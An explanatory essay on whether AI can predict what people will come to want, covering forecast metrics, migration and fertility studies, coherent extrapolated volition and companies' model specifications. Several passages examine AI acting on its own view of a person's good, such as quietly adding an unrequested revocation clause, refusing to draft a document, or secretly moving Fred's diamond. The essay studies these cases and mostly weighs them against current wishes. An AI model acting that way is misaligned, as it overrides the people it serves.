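# Can AI systems predict what people will come to want better than people can?

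## What counts as predicting what someone will come to want

Preference forecasting means predicting what a person will want in the future. People do it for themselves when they choose a degree, sign a mortgage or decide to have a child. Researchers now use AI for the same purpose, giving it survey answers, diaries and records of how other people's lives went. The subject matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human wishes, because those wishes change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she later makes such a request, the assistant can honour her old wish or her new one. Whether an AI can predict what Alice will come to want better than she can is an empirical question, and answering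 it requires being clear about what "want" means and how to judge whether a forecast was right.

### Current, future and reflective preferences

Suppose a Dutch nurse has a job offer from a hospital in Canada, and she tells a friend today that she would rather stay in the Netherlands. Her current preference is what she wants now, judging by what she says or chooses. Her future preference is what she will actually want at a stated later date, for example whether in three years she will want to be living in Canada or the Netherlands. Her reflective preference is what she would want under better conditions for judging, such as already knowing what the job and the winters are like and having had a year to think. Working out a reflective preference from facts about her as she is now is called extrapolation.

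A researcher can check a forecast of what the nurse will want in three years by asking her then, but there is no such way to check a forecast of what she would want if she were better informed. Her answer in three years is a poor substitute because, although she will know more about Canada, she may also have drifted apart from her friends or simply got used to things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates preference changes that come from learning from those that come from drift, volition or personal transformation, where the later preference is no more informed or rational than the earlier one. A forecaster could correctly predict what every migrant will want without knowing which kind of change caused it.

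Even the future preference can be checked only in part. The nurse has one future preference if she goes and another if she stays, and she will be able to report only one of them. The choice of date matters too. *The New State That We Are Building* mentions, in its review of earlier work, two studies that measured migrants' values before and after a move.

Both studies found a shift in values, but in the one that followed migrants for two years, their values later returned to where they started. A forecast of lasting change would have seemed correct until the values changed back.

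Even unlimited data about a person may not help predict their reflective preferences. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof. Imagine two worlds. In one, the nurse stays home because she loves her town, and staying is best for her. In the other, she stays out of a fear she would disown if she thought it through, and going is best. Her diary is the same in both. A procedure that has only the diary must behave identically in the two worlds, so if it recommends staying with probability q, it recommends going with probability at most 1 − q. One of these probabilities is at most a half, so in at least one world the procedure is right at most half the time. A longer diary doesn't change this if it is still the same in both worlds. The proof doesn't rule out learning preferences by other means, since her answer to a well-chosen question might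 distinguish the two worlds.

### Feelings, tastes, values and outcomes

Researchers seldom predict wants as such. They predict things that stand near them, and the distance varies.

Predictions are often about how someone will feel. Lönnqvist, Leikas and colleagues (2015), in *The Mixed Blessings of Migration*, followed people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland, measuring them once before the move and three times after. Their life satisfaction rose while their self-esteem fell. The sample shrank from 225 to 85, so the later figures describe only those who kept answering. A forecast that these migrants would "feel better" would be right about life satisfaction but wrong about self-esteem, and neither scale measures whether a migrant wants to be in Finland.

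Tastes are likings for particular things, such as a cuisine, a climate or a level of financial risk. They are closer to wants, and psychologists and economists use the term "projection bias" for the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble today's more than they will. Values are more general ideas of what is desirable, such as security or achievement. Some values are more stable than others. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* cites a two-year study of Australian adults in which the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers was 0.58 for self-direction and only 0.26 for power.

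Life outcomes, such as a birth, a job or a move, are the easiest to check, and much of the evidence on prediction concerns them. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) adapted a language model to the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German household survey. The model got the type of a person's next life event right 62% of the time, against 58% for the best conventional method, and got both the event and the age right 35% of the time, against 15%. This is a real advance in forecasting life events, but a person may not have wanted the divorce or change of job that appears in such a record.

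Migration shows the gap between wanting to do something and doing it. In the Dutch surveys behind *Explaining emigration intentions and behaviour in the Netherlands, 2005-10* (2013), 34% of native-born residents who said they intended to emigrate had done so within five years. The main difference between those who left and those who had not was health, so a model that predicted departures from medical records might do well without identifying who wanted to go. People also do things they did not expect to do. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that among partnered Dutch women who did not expect another child, 12 of 337 had one within three years.

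Predicting one thing about people well is weak evidence that a method can predict another. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same data and methods to predict 484 different facts about American children and their families when the children were 15. The data came from repeated measurements of the same children from birth to age 9. Accuracy was measured by R², where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. R² was 0.53 for household income, but the median across all outcomes was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the models did no better than predicting the average.

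When Sivak and colleagues retrained two of their survey models without people's stated intentions to have children, the models performed substantially worse. They had been predicting births largely from a want that people had already reported, which is a different task from predicting how that want will change.

### What a forecast has to beat

Meteorologists have long distinguished accuracy from skill. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of forecast specialists, defines skill as accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast. The comparison is needed because some weather is easy to predict. For example, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will be accurate but nearly worthless. The National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* lists among the usual references persistence, which assumes the weather will stay as it is,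 and climatology, which assumes it will match the long-run average.

Both have counterparts for preferences. The no-change forecast is that the nurse will want in three years what she wants today, and it is the minimum any forecaster should beat. The average of similar people is what other nurses of her age and circumstances turned out to want. Preferences also allow a third comparison that weather does not, the self-forecast, which is the nurse's own prediction of what she will later want, feel or do. A model can comfortably beat the average of similar people without predicting anything the nurse had not already predicted herself.

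How much better a complex model appears to predict can depend on the simple model it is compared with. Cantrell and colleagues tried up to 15,160 models per outcome and compared the best one with a regression on a single variable. The median gain in R² was 0.01. The gain was much larger for height at 15, where the best model had an R² of 0.62, against 0.33 for a regression on sex alone. But when the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9 to the regression, its R² also reached 0.62.

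### The limit that noise sets

People do not always give the same answer twice. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs in every session over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to an identical pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some of these changes may be reconsideration, but some come from tiredness or inattention, which no forecaster can foresee.

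The usual gauge is test-retest reliability, the agreement between a person's answers when a researcher repeats the question after a short time. For willingness to take financial risk, *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.57 over six months. If each answer is a stable attitude plus random error, the attitude accounts for 57% of the variation in answers. A forecaster who knew everyone's attitude perfectly could then predict the next answer with an R² of at most 0.57, which is a correlation of about 0.75. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because some people really change their minds between the two interviews. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats human retest figures as lower bounds for this reason. Averaging answers to several questions also raises the limit, because their errors partly cancel.

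In an invented survey, people rate how much they want to live abroad, then rate it again three years later. Forecasts of the second rating are scored by mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and rating, so lower is better. Of that error, 0.6 is measurement noise that nobody can remove.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 1.5 | 0% |
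| Self-forecasts | 1.2 | 33% |
| Model | 1.0 | 56% |
| Noise alone | 0.6 | 100% |

The possible improvement is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. Self-forecasts achieve 0.3 of it, or 33%, and the model achieves 0.5, or 56%. Dividing by 1.5 instead would ignore the noise and give 20% and 33%, making both forecasters look worse than they are.

But the model in this example could have achieved its result without foreseeing any change, because today's answers contain noise too. If that noise is the same size as the later noise and independent of it, the no-change error of 1.5 consists of 0.6 from noise in today's answers, 0.6 from noise in the later ones and 0.3 from real change in what people want. A forecaster who asked each person several times today, averaged away the noise and then predicted no change would have an error of 0.9 and beat the model. Noise makes up 80% of the movement in these invented answers,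 which is plausible. *Same Person, Different Advice* estimates 60% to 80% for answers about financial risk that American households gave in 2007 and again in 2009.

### Ranking people and predicting one person's change

Suppose the nurse has always been keener on living abroad than her sister, and a model correctly predicts that she still will be in three years. The model has predicted a difference between two people, but it may have missed a change within one of them if the nurse's own enthusiasm collapsed in the second year.

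Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences*, measured how well a model captured differences between people and, separately, changes within each person. Their participants, 238 people from a World Trade Center health programme, recorded daily video diaries and rated their symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The model estimated each day's severity from that day's transcript. It was tested on later days from people whose earlier diaries it had been given. Its estimates of each person's average level correlated with their ratings at 0.96, but its estimates of their ups and downs around that level correlated at only 0.30. Pooling all the days gave 0.66, which mostly reflected differences between people in average severity. The model estimated present symptoms, not future wants, but a pooled correlation combines these two kinds of accuracy in any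 data with many observations per person.

Group trends can mislead in a similar way. Researchers in the INPRES project, the source of the life satisfaction and self-esteem data above, measured the values of 145 migrants to Finland before and after the move, about 19 months apart. As a group, the migrants came to care more about security and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people) and less about power and achievement. This shift was reliable, but any two migrants' patterns of change shared only 2% of their variance. A forecast based on the group average, though right about migrants in general, would have been of little use in predicting how the nurse's values would change.

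### Precision, recall and F1

For yes-or-no events, researchers count hits and misses. *Selection of migrants and realization of migration intentions* sorts Hungarian speakers in Transylvania into four groups by whether they planned to move and whether they did. If we treat each plan as a forecast, the four groups form a table like the one below, which uses invented counts for 1,000 people.

| | Moved | Stayed |
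|---|---:|---:|
| Planned to move | 60 (expected migrants) | 20 (dreamers) |
| No plan to move | 40 (unexpected migrants) | 880 (stayers) |

The plans match what happened for 940 people, or 94%, but a forecast that nobody will move would be right for 90%. Precision is the share of predicted moves that took place, 60 of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of actual moves that were predicted, 60 of 100, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67. It is low when either precision or recall is low. For example, predicting that everyone will move gives a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%, so F1 is only 0.18.

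The 34% of intending Dutch emigrants who left is a precision in this sense. Wanner (2020), in *Can Migrants' Emigration Intentions Predict Their Actual Behaviors?*, found a much higher precision among migrants in Switzerland, where 71% of those who wanted to leave did so within two years. The populations and time spans differ, so we can't conclude from these figures that one group knew better what it wanted.

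F1 scores are also hard to compare between groups, because they depend on how common the event is. If only 50 of the 1,000 people moved, and the forecast caught movers and misjudged stayers at the same rates as before, F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.59. Sivak and colleagues had this problem when they compared two sources of data on Dutch births over three years. Their best model on survey data had a precision of 91%, a recall of 66% and an F1 of 0.76, while their best on government registers had 55%, 64% and 0.59. But births were more common in the survey sample, and when the researchers matched the rates, the survey score fell to 0.63. For comparison with the original 0.76, a simple model using only people's stated intentions scored 0.64. The researchers also simulated chance in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that the highest achievable score on the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94.

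Scoring well at predicting preferences does not settle what an AI system should do with its forecasts. Keswani and colleagues watched people change their answers and asked whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither. There are three main views. The first is that AI should serve people's reflective preferences, as in coherent extrapolated volition, which *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) summarises as what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united. The second is that AI should follow what people want and endorse now, even when a forecast suggests that they will later want something else. The third is that there is often no settled future preference to predict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues from research on judgment that people build their preferences when someone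 asks for them, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that they also build them while dealing with AI systems.

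## The case for aligning AI to what people would want on reflection

People sometimes ask for things because they are mistaken about the facts. A patient may ask for a drug without knowing that it reacts badly with another one, and a good doctor will not simply prescribe it. This idea is older than AI, but those who want AI to serve reflective preferences think it applies to AI too. An AI may know far more than the person it is helping, and in their view it should be guided by what the person would ask for with the same knowledge.

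### The ideal adviser

Philosophers developed the idea of what people would want on reflection as an account of what is good for a person. Henry Sidgwick, in the seventh edition of *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), considered the proposal that a person's good is what they would now desire if they could foresee and fully imagine the consequences of every course open to them. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), turned this into a test for desires. A desire is rational if it survives what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. The Dutch nurse's wish to stay at home fails this test if it would fade once she had properly taken in what the Canadian job was like.

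Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, or that milk would make him worse while clear fluids would help. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his own body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, and on Railton's account that is why they are good for Lonnie.

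The relevant standard is what the informed self would want the actual self to want, which can differ from what the informed self would want for itself. For example, a fully informed nurse might well want her actual self to take a trial month at the Canadian hospital, even though she would not need one herself because she would already know what it was like.

Ideal-adviser theories are attractive because they allow people to be wrong about their own good without using somebody else's values to define it. Lonnie-Plus is an idealized version of Lonnie, with the same constitution and much the same concerns. However, these theories only define a person's good. They don't settle whether anyone else may act on it against the person's wishes.

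### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied a similar idea to machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wanted to define what an AI far more capable than any human should try to do. He begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in the sense Yudkowsky calls "volition", he wants box B. Somebody who knew where the diamond was and gave Fred box A would not be helping him.

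A volition in this sense is a reflective preference, which the AI would have to extrapolate from what it knows about Fred, perhaps including a complete readout of his brain. Yudkowsky names three things that make the result less trustworthy. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now, and it ranges from results he would readily agree with once he heard the explanation to results he would find incomprehensible.

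The AI would extrapolate the wishes of everyone now alive. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on Arbital, a website that explained AI alignment ideas, defends this choice partly because rival groups could agree on it. It includes young children and uncontacted peoples, who cannot object to the project but will have to live with its results. Animals and the dead get no vote of their own. If people would decide on reflection to protect animals, their extrapolated wishes would already include that, whereas giving animals a vote from the start might make a mistake permanent. A commenter on the page doubted that equal weight for living people is the obvious choice. Others might propose weighting people by their present influence or counting future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors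 and regulators whose cooperation the plan needs.

**The idealising conditions.** In the 2004 version, the AI asks what people would want if they:

- *knew more*, as Fred would if he knew which box held the diamond;
- *thought faster*, like someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought would find a simple way;
- *were more the people they wished they were*. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the desire, the AI should leave it out;
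- *had grown up farther together*, because people change one another's minds, and the AI should not model each of them thinking alone in a padded cell.

Arbital's version is more demanding in some respects. People would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments at the AI's speed, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control.

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many people's volitions, where those volitions are predictable and free of contradiction and no strong disagreement counters them. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a particular future. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could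 understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. Before finishing the paper, he decided that such rules probably did not belong in the AI's starting design, because they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

Combining wishes of different strengths remains a hard problem. Arbital suggests drawing on a parliamentary model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which each delegate has limited influence and can concentrate it on the questions they care about most. A minority strongly opposed to cruelty to animals could then prevail over a majority who hardly cared. But in a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had identified. In the original model, if the delegates fail to agree, one of them is chosen at random to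 be dictator. Suppose that 1% want to create a hell for everyone else, that the rest would choose a heaven for all, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the 99%, the expected value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand every resource in exchange for not creating hell.

Where people would disagree even on reflection, the AI should leave the matter alone. GreaterWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a topic page on a site that mirrors the LessWrong forum, quotes Yudkowsky's clarification that "coherent" means the AI acts only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, and elsewhere keeps acceptable options open. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want to avoid being killed by a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but people would differ about pizza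 toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and not interfere with the choice of toppings. If the results are too chaotic to interpret, the 2004 design requires the AI to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. Critics who think that idealisation has no single result doubt that the AI would find much agreement to act on.

The first result need not be final either. Yudkowsky describes the proposal as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for working out what procedure people's extrapolated selves would want. Those selves might choose a different kind of AI, or none.

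### Why not settle for present values, or future ones?

The main argument for aligning AI to what people would want on reflection is that their present values may contain serious mistakes. An example on Arbital is a superintelligence built by the ancient Greeks. If they had simply given it their own values, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle forever. Yudkowsky points out that racial segregation on American buses was within living memory when he was writing, and that later generations may be just as appalled by something that seems normal now. A fixed list of principles provides no way to correct such mistakes, even if its writers think the principles are good.

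Coherent extrapolated volition aims at what people would want if they learned more facts, heard more arguments and understood themselves better, which may differ from what they will come to want. Arbital rejects having the AI forecast what people will value in a thousand years and serve that, because "not every change is an improvement". The AI would itself affect what people came to value, and even if it did nothing, people might damage their own minds while trying to modify them. Even a perfect forecast of future preferences would therefore not determine what the AI should do under coherent extrapolated volition.

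Advocates of aligning AI to what people would want on reflection also think that people who disagree about values could agree on this procedure. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, or one that used the average, but both might accept an AI that weighed the evidence properly. The comparison works best before the answer is known, because once the AI gave a result, the losing side would have a reason to reject the method.

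### A warning to builders

Arbital recommends the proposal only to those "extremely confident of your ability to align it on complicated targets", and advises against trying it with a first advanced AI. An AI with this goal would act on its own in an open-ended way, which makes it harder to keep safe than one with a limited task. The goal also refers back to itself, and even interpreting phrases like "know more" depends on values. If artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) is 20 years away or less, Arbital suggests starting with a system that performs a relatively simple task and leaving extrapolation for later.

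Checking the result would also be difficult. Greeks who looked at the output of their own extrapolation might be horrified by the lack of glorious deaths and override it, but if they refused to look, they might miss a fault that destroyed them. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would inspect the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital describes a more elaborate check, in which the AI would discard the result for humanity if it predicted that its builders would reject that result on reflection. It would then repeat the extrapolation without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. If it predicted that the builders would reject the new result too, it would shut down.

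### Simpler versions of the target

People often use the term for a single person's idealised wishes, as GreaterWrong notes. The AI is then told, roughly, to "do what I would have wanted you to do". In Arbital's example, a friend asks for orange juice, but there is none in the refrigerator, so you bring lemonade because you think they would have asked for it if they had seen inside. This version avoids having to combine billions of people's wishes. But the AI still has to know how the person would think under better conditions, and writing the instruction down does not ensure that a machine will follow it.

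A person's own preferences can also conflict. Someone ordering a pizza might choose onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. Arbital argues that there are still better and worse ways to help. You could offer all three at once, explain the inconsistency and ask again, or let them pick their own toppings and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

The philosopher David Sobel objects that an ideal adviser might find the actual person's life so poor compared with its own that it would want that life to end. A commenter on the Arbital page suggests giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see the person as misinformed and could recommend ways to improve their life.

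Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed defining an AI's goal through a process of deliberation in *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012). The first step is to infer a precise mathematical description of a particular person's mind from data about their brain or behaviour. The second is to define a hypothetical environment in which that person has an enormous amount of time and computing power to think, run experiments and consult simulated colleagues. At the end, the person writes down a utility function, which assigns a score to every possible outcome. The AI's goal is to achieve a high score under that function.

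Running this process would be infeasible, so the AI instead reasons about what the process would probably produce, much as a mathematician can have good reasons to believe something about a number without calculating it. For instance, the AI might be confident from the start that no such deliberation would end in favour of killing everyone. Yudkowsky lists the ways in which people should improve, while Christiano leaves most of that to the person deliberating. The choice of person and environment still matters, and Christiano later wrote that he did not consider the scheme an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

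### The argument from misprediction

The proposals above concern machines of great power, but there is a more ordinary argument for serving reflective preferences. It can be set out in four premises:

1. People often misjudge what they will want. *(Empirical)*
2. Better information would remove some of that error. *(Empirical)*
3. An AI can have this information, and can work out what the person would want if they had it too. *(Empirical)*
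4. When a person's current want rests on such an error, serving them means acting on the corrected want. *(Moral)*

So in those cases, an AI serves people better if it acts on what they would want with better information, not on what they want now.

Psychologists have collected much evidence on the first premise, though its strength varies between feelings, tastes and values. The second premise does not follow from the first. The nurse might read every statistic on how migrants fare and still be unable to imagine a February in Manitoba, which is why Brandt asked for vividness as well as facts. The third premise combines two abilities, and an AI could have one without the other. It might learn from the records of 10,000 other nurses how people like her usually feel after a move, but not which of her reasons for staying she would still hold if she saw those records.

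Forecasting cannot establish the fourth premise. Its appeal comes from cases like Fred's, and Yudkowsky gives four descriptions of what goes wrong when Fred gets box A. Fred is disappointed, which is a feeling. He will later wish he had chosen box B, which is a future preference. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, which is a current preference. He would have chosen box B had he known the facts, which is a reflective preference. All four favour box B, so it is easy to treat them as one reason.

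The nurse's future preference could favour Canada while her reflective preference favours the Netherlands. Suppose that if she moves, she will lose touch with her old friends, stop missing them, and be glad after three years that she went. If someone described this whole process to her today, she might be appalled at the thought of no longer missing her friends and prefer to stay. The argument is therefore strongest when the person has a settled aim and is wrong about how to achieve it, like Lonnie with his milk, and much weaker when the forecast depends on the person acquiring new aims.

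Yudkowsky's options for acting on Fred's corrected want include telling him to ask for box B, opening the boxes so that he can see, and quietly moving the diamond into box A. If Fred believes what he is told, his current preference changes and the conflict disappears, so the argument supports overriding him only when an explanation is impossible or fails to convince him. Between friends, Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should claim to be acting on his volition, because people extrapolate badly and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He does not extend this rule to superintelligence. He thinks a genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it on his orders would be little different from a murder weapon.

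### What AI companies ask of their models

Companies now use a modest form of this idea in the documents that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses the text in training. It applies the idea most directly to dependence on AI, which it accepts where the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on Claude. A user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. But a user who has said they want to improve their own skills might not, on reflection, endorse simply being given the code.

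Under the constitution, Claude should also look beyond the literal request to the person's final goals and long-term wellbeing. But Claude should not make too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude considers unwise, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values well enough to handle situations that their instructions do not cover. The passage on reflection, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, asks the model to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences",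 or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, the model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email.

The same passage warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that would substitute the model's judgment for the user's. The model may help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of where that reflection will lead as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI applies this to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself, as well as from users. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the AI should warn people when they are being foolish and then let them go ahead.

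Both companies therefore accept part of the argument from misprediction. They want their models to notice when a request may rest on an error and to respond mainly by speaking up or asking. Neither document authorises a model to override a person's objection because it predicts they would want something else on reflection, as coherent extrapolated volition sometimes would. The documents are also statements of intent. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick, quotes OpenAI's caveat that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

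## The case for following what people want and endorse now

People who think AI should follow current preferences argue that even a perfect forecast of what someone will want would not settle what to do, because a person's future preferences do not automatically have authority over their present ones. A company might have a weaker reason for leaving decisions to users, which is that its AI is bad at predicting what they will want.

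### The young Russian nobleman

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), which describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". In middle age he does lose them, and asks her to let him revoke the document.

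Suppose the young man had an AI aligned to his future preferences, and it correctly predicted that at fifty he would want to keep the land. It would refuse to draft the document, or quietly add a way to revoke it that he had not asked for. It might also discourage him from signing political petitions, since Parfit (1984) points out in *Reasons and Persons* that a person who gave equal weight to present and future desires would have to avoid embarrassing a more conservative later self. The young man wants the document because he has already made the same forecast, so the AI would not be correcting a mistake.

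His wife's position is harder. Someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit allows for cases where something clouds judgment, as when a smoker asks a friend never to give them cigarettes and later begs for one, but the middle-aged husband is thinking clearly. The fact that he told her in advance to ignore him doesn't change this. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order, but then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. Parfit concludes that she can believe she is still bound only if she regards the young man she married as, in some sense, a different self, on whose behalf the older man cannot release her.

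Following current preferences therefore gives different answers at different times. While the man is young, his AI should help him draft the document. When he later wants to keep the land and asks to revoke the document, an AI that always obeyed the latest instruction would help him do that too. Refusing would require a further principle, that people can bind their later selves. Alice's case, in which she asked her assistant to ignore her future requests for unhealthy food, raises the same problem, although a craving is closer to the smoker's case.

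### Why the later self has no automatic authority

Parfit's argument applies to wants that rest on a judgment about what is worthwhile. He borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man who loves risk and strong emotions believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If his present and future values were mere preferences, the man might prudently keep both ways of life open. But he thinks the later values are worthless, and he cannot give them equal weight while he believes that. Parfit compares this with ordinary belief. People can admit that they may one day stop believing something true, but they cannot sincerely say that something is true and that they don't believe it.

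One objection is that people grow wiser. Parfit answers that if the young man trusts his older self's judgment, and can already see what that self will conclude, he has in effect changed his mind. If he expects age to corrupt him, he has no reason to defer to his older self. Parfit notes that many poets choose worse poems for each new edition of their selected works. If trusting one's present values over one's later ones still seems arrogant, that would also be a reason to give equal weight to the values of other thoughtful people, not only to those of one's future self.

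Tastes are different, because an adviser can act on a forecast of them without giving the future self any authority. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a high-octane theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. A good adviser would tell him not to pay, because he would be paying for enjoyment he is unlikely to get.

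The harder case is someone of thirty who knows they will suffer at ninety and doesn't care. Most people would say that the future pain gives them a reason to act now, whatever they currently want. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, accepts that a person's future reasons sometimes have authority when they decide what to do now. This is consistent with the claim that the later self has no *automatic* authority, but an AI that never gave the later self any weight would be hard to defend.

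Predicting that someone will be glad of a choice doesn't show that they should make it, either. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. She can predict that she would love the child and reasonably be glad she had it. Harman thinks she should still wait, because she would probably be just as glad of a child she had in her twenties.

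Harman's explanation is that what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love, and this changes. A better-informed future belief is a good guide to what to believe now because beliefs are always judged by whether they are true, but preferences have no such fixed standard. Expecting to be glad about a choice is still useful evidence when the gladness would reflect something the person already cares about, such as finishing a piece of work. But if the Dutch nurse goes to Canada, she might be glad because she met her husband there, and if she stays, she might be glad because she kept her friends. Even a perfect prediction of both outcomes would not be enough for an AI to decide which to recommend.

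### Weighing past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew thinks people should not have to choose between their present and future values. He compares a person to a company made up of their selves at different times, with the current self as chief executive. Each self gives every option a utility score. The current self decides how much weight each self gets and chooses the option with the highest weighted average. If the outcomes are uncertain, the current self uses its own estimates of how likely they are.

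One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Her past and present selves value life in the police at 2 and life in conservation at 6. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and her future self will value life in the police at 18. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same. If her future self gets a weight of *w* and her past and present selves share the rest, the police option scores 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, or 2 + 16*w*, and conservation scores 6. She should therefore join the police if *w* is more than a quarter. These numbers are invented.

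| Weights on past, present and future selves | Police | Conservation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 6 | 6 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 7.3 | 6 |

An AI could predict every utility correctly and still not know what Aneri should do, because the answer depends on how much weight each of her selves gets. Pettigrew thinks rationality leaves the weights largely open, but suggests that Aneri might give less to selves who share fewer of her memories and beliefs, or whose values are far from her own. She might also give some to a past self whose sacrifices she benefits from. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew adds that we owe future selves some weight because our decisions affect them, although we may be allowed to favour our present values. Giving future selves some weight rules out the first row of the table, so Pettigrew's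 view supports the case for current preferences only in part.

If people give less weight to future selves whose values are far from their current ones, they may bind themselves to values that seem worse. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando wants to commit 10% of his pension to charity, but expects that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Because those later values are far from his own, he can give them less weight and bind himself to donate. Burri (2022) reverses the case in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*. Fernanda wants the portraits now and will later want to give to charity. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to buy the portraits, although her later values seem better.

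Fernanda's case also suggests that readers may side with the young Russian because they admire his cause, not because he is the present self. Burri suggests giving more weight to morally better values, which Pettigrew's method allows. But then a value's authority would depend on how good it is, regardless of when the person held it, and somebody would have to judge that. People who want AI to follow current preferences can accept that Fernanda's later values are better and still insist that she should be the one to judge.

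### Wanting something and endorsing the want

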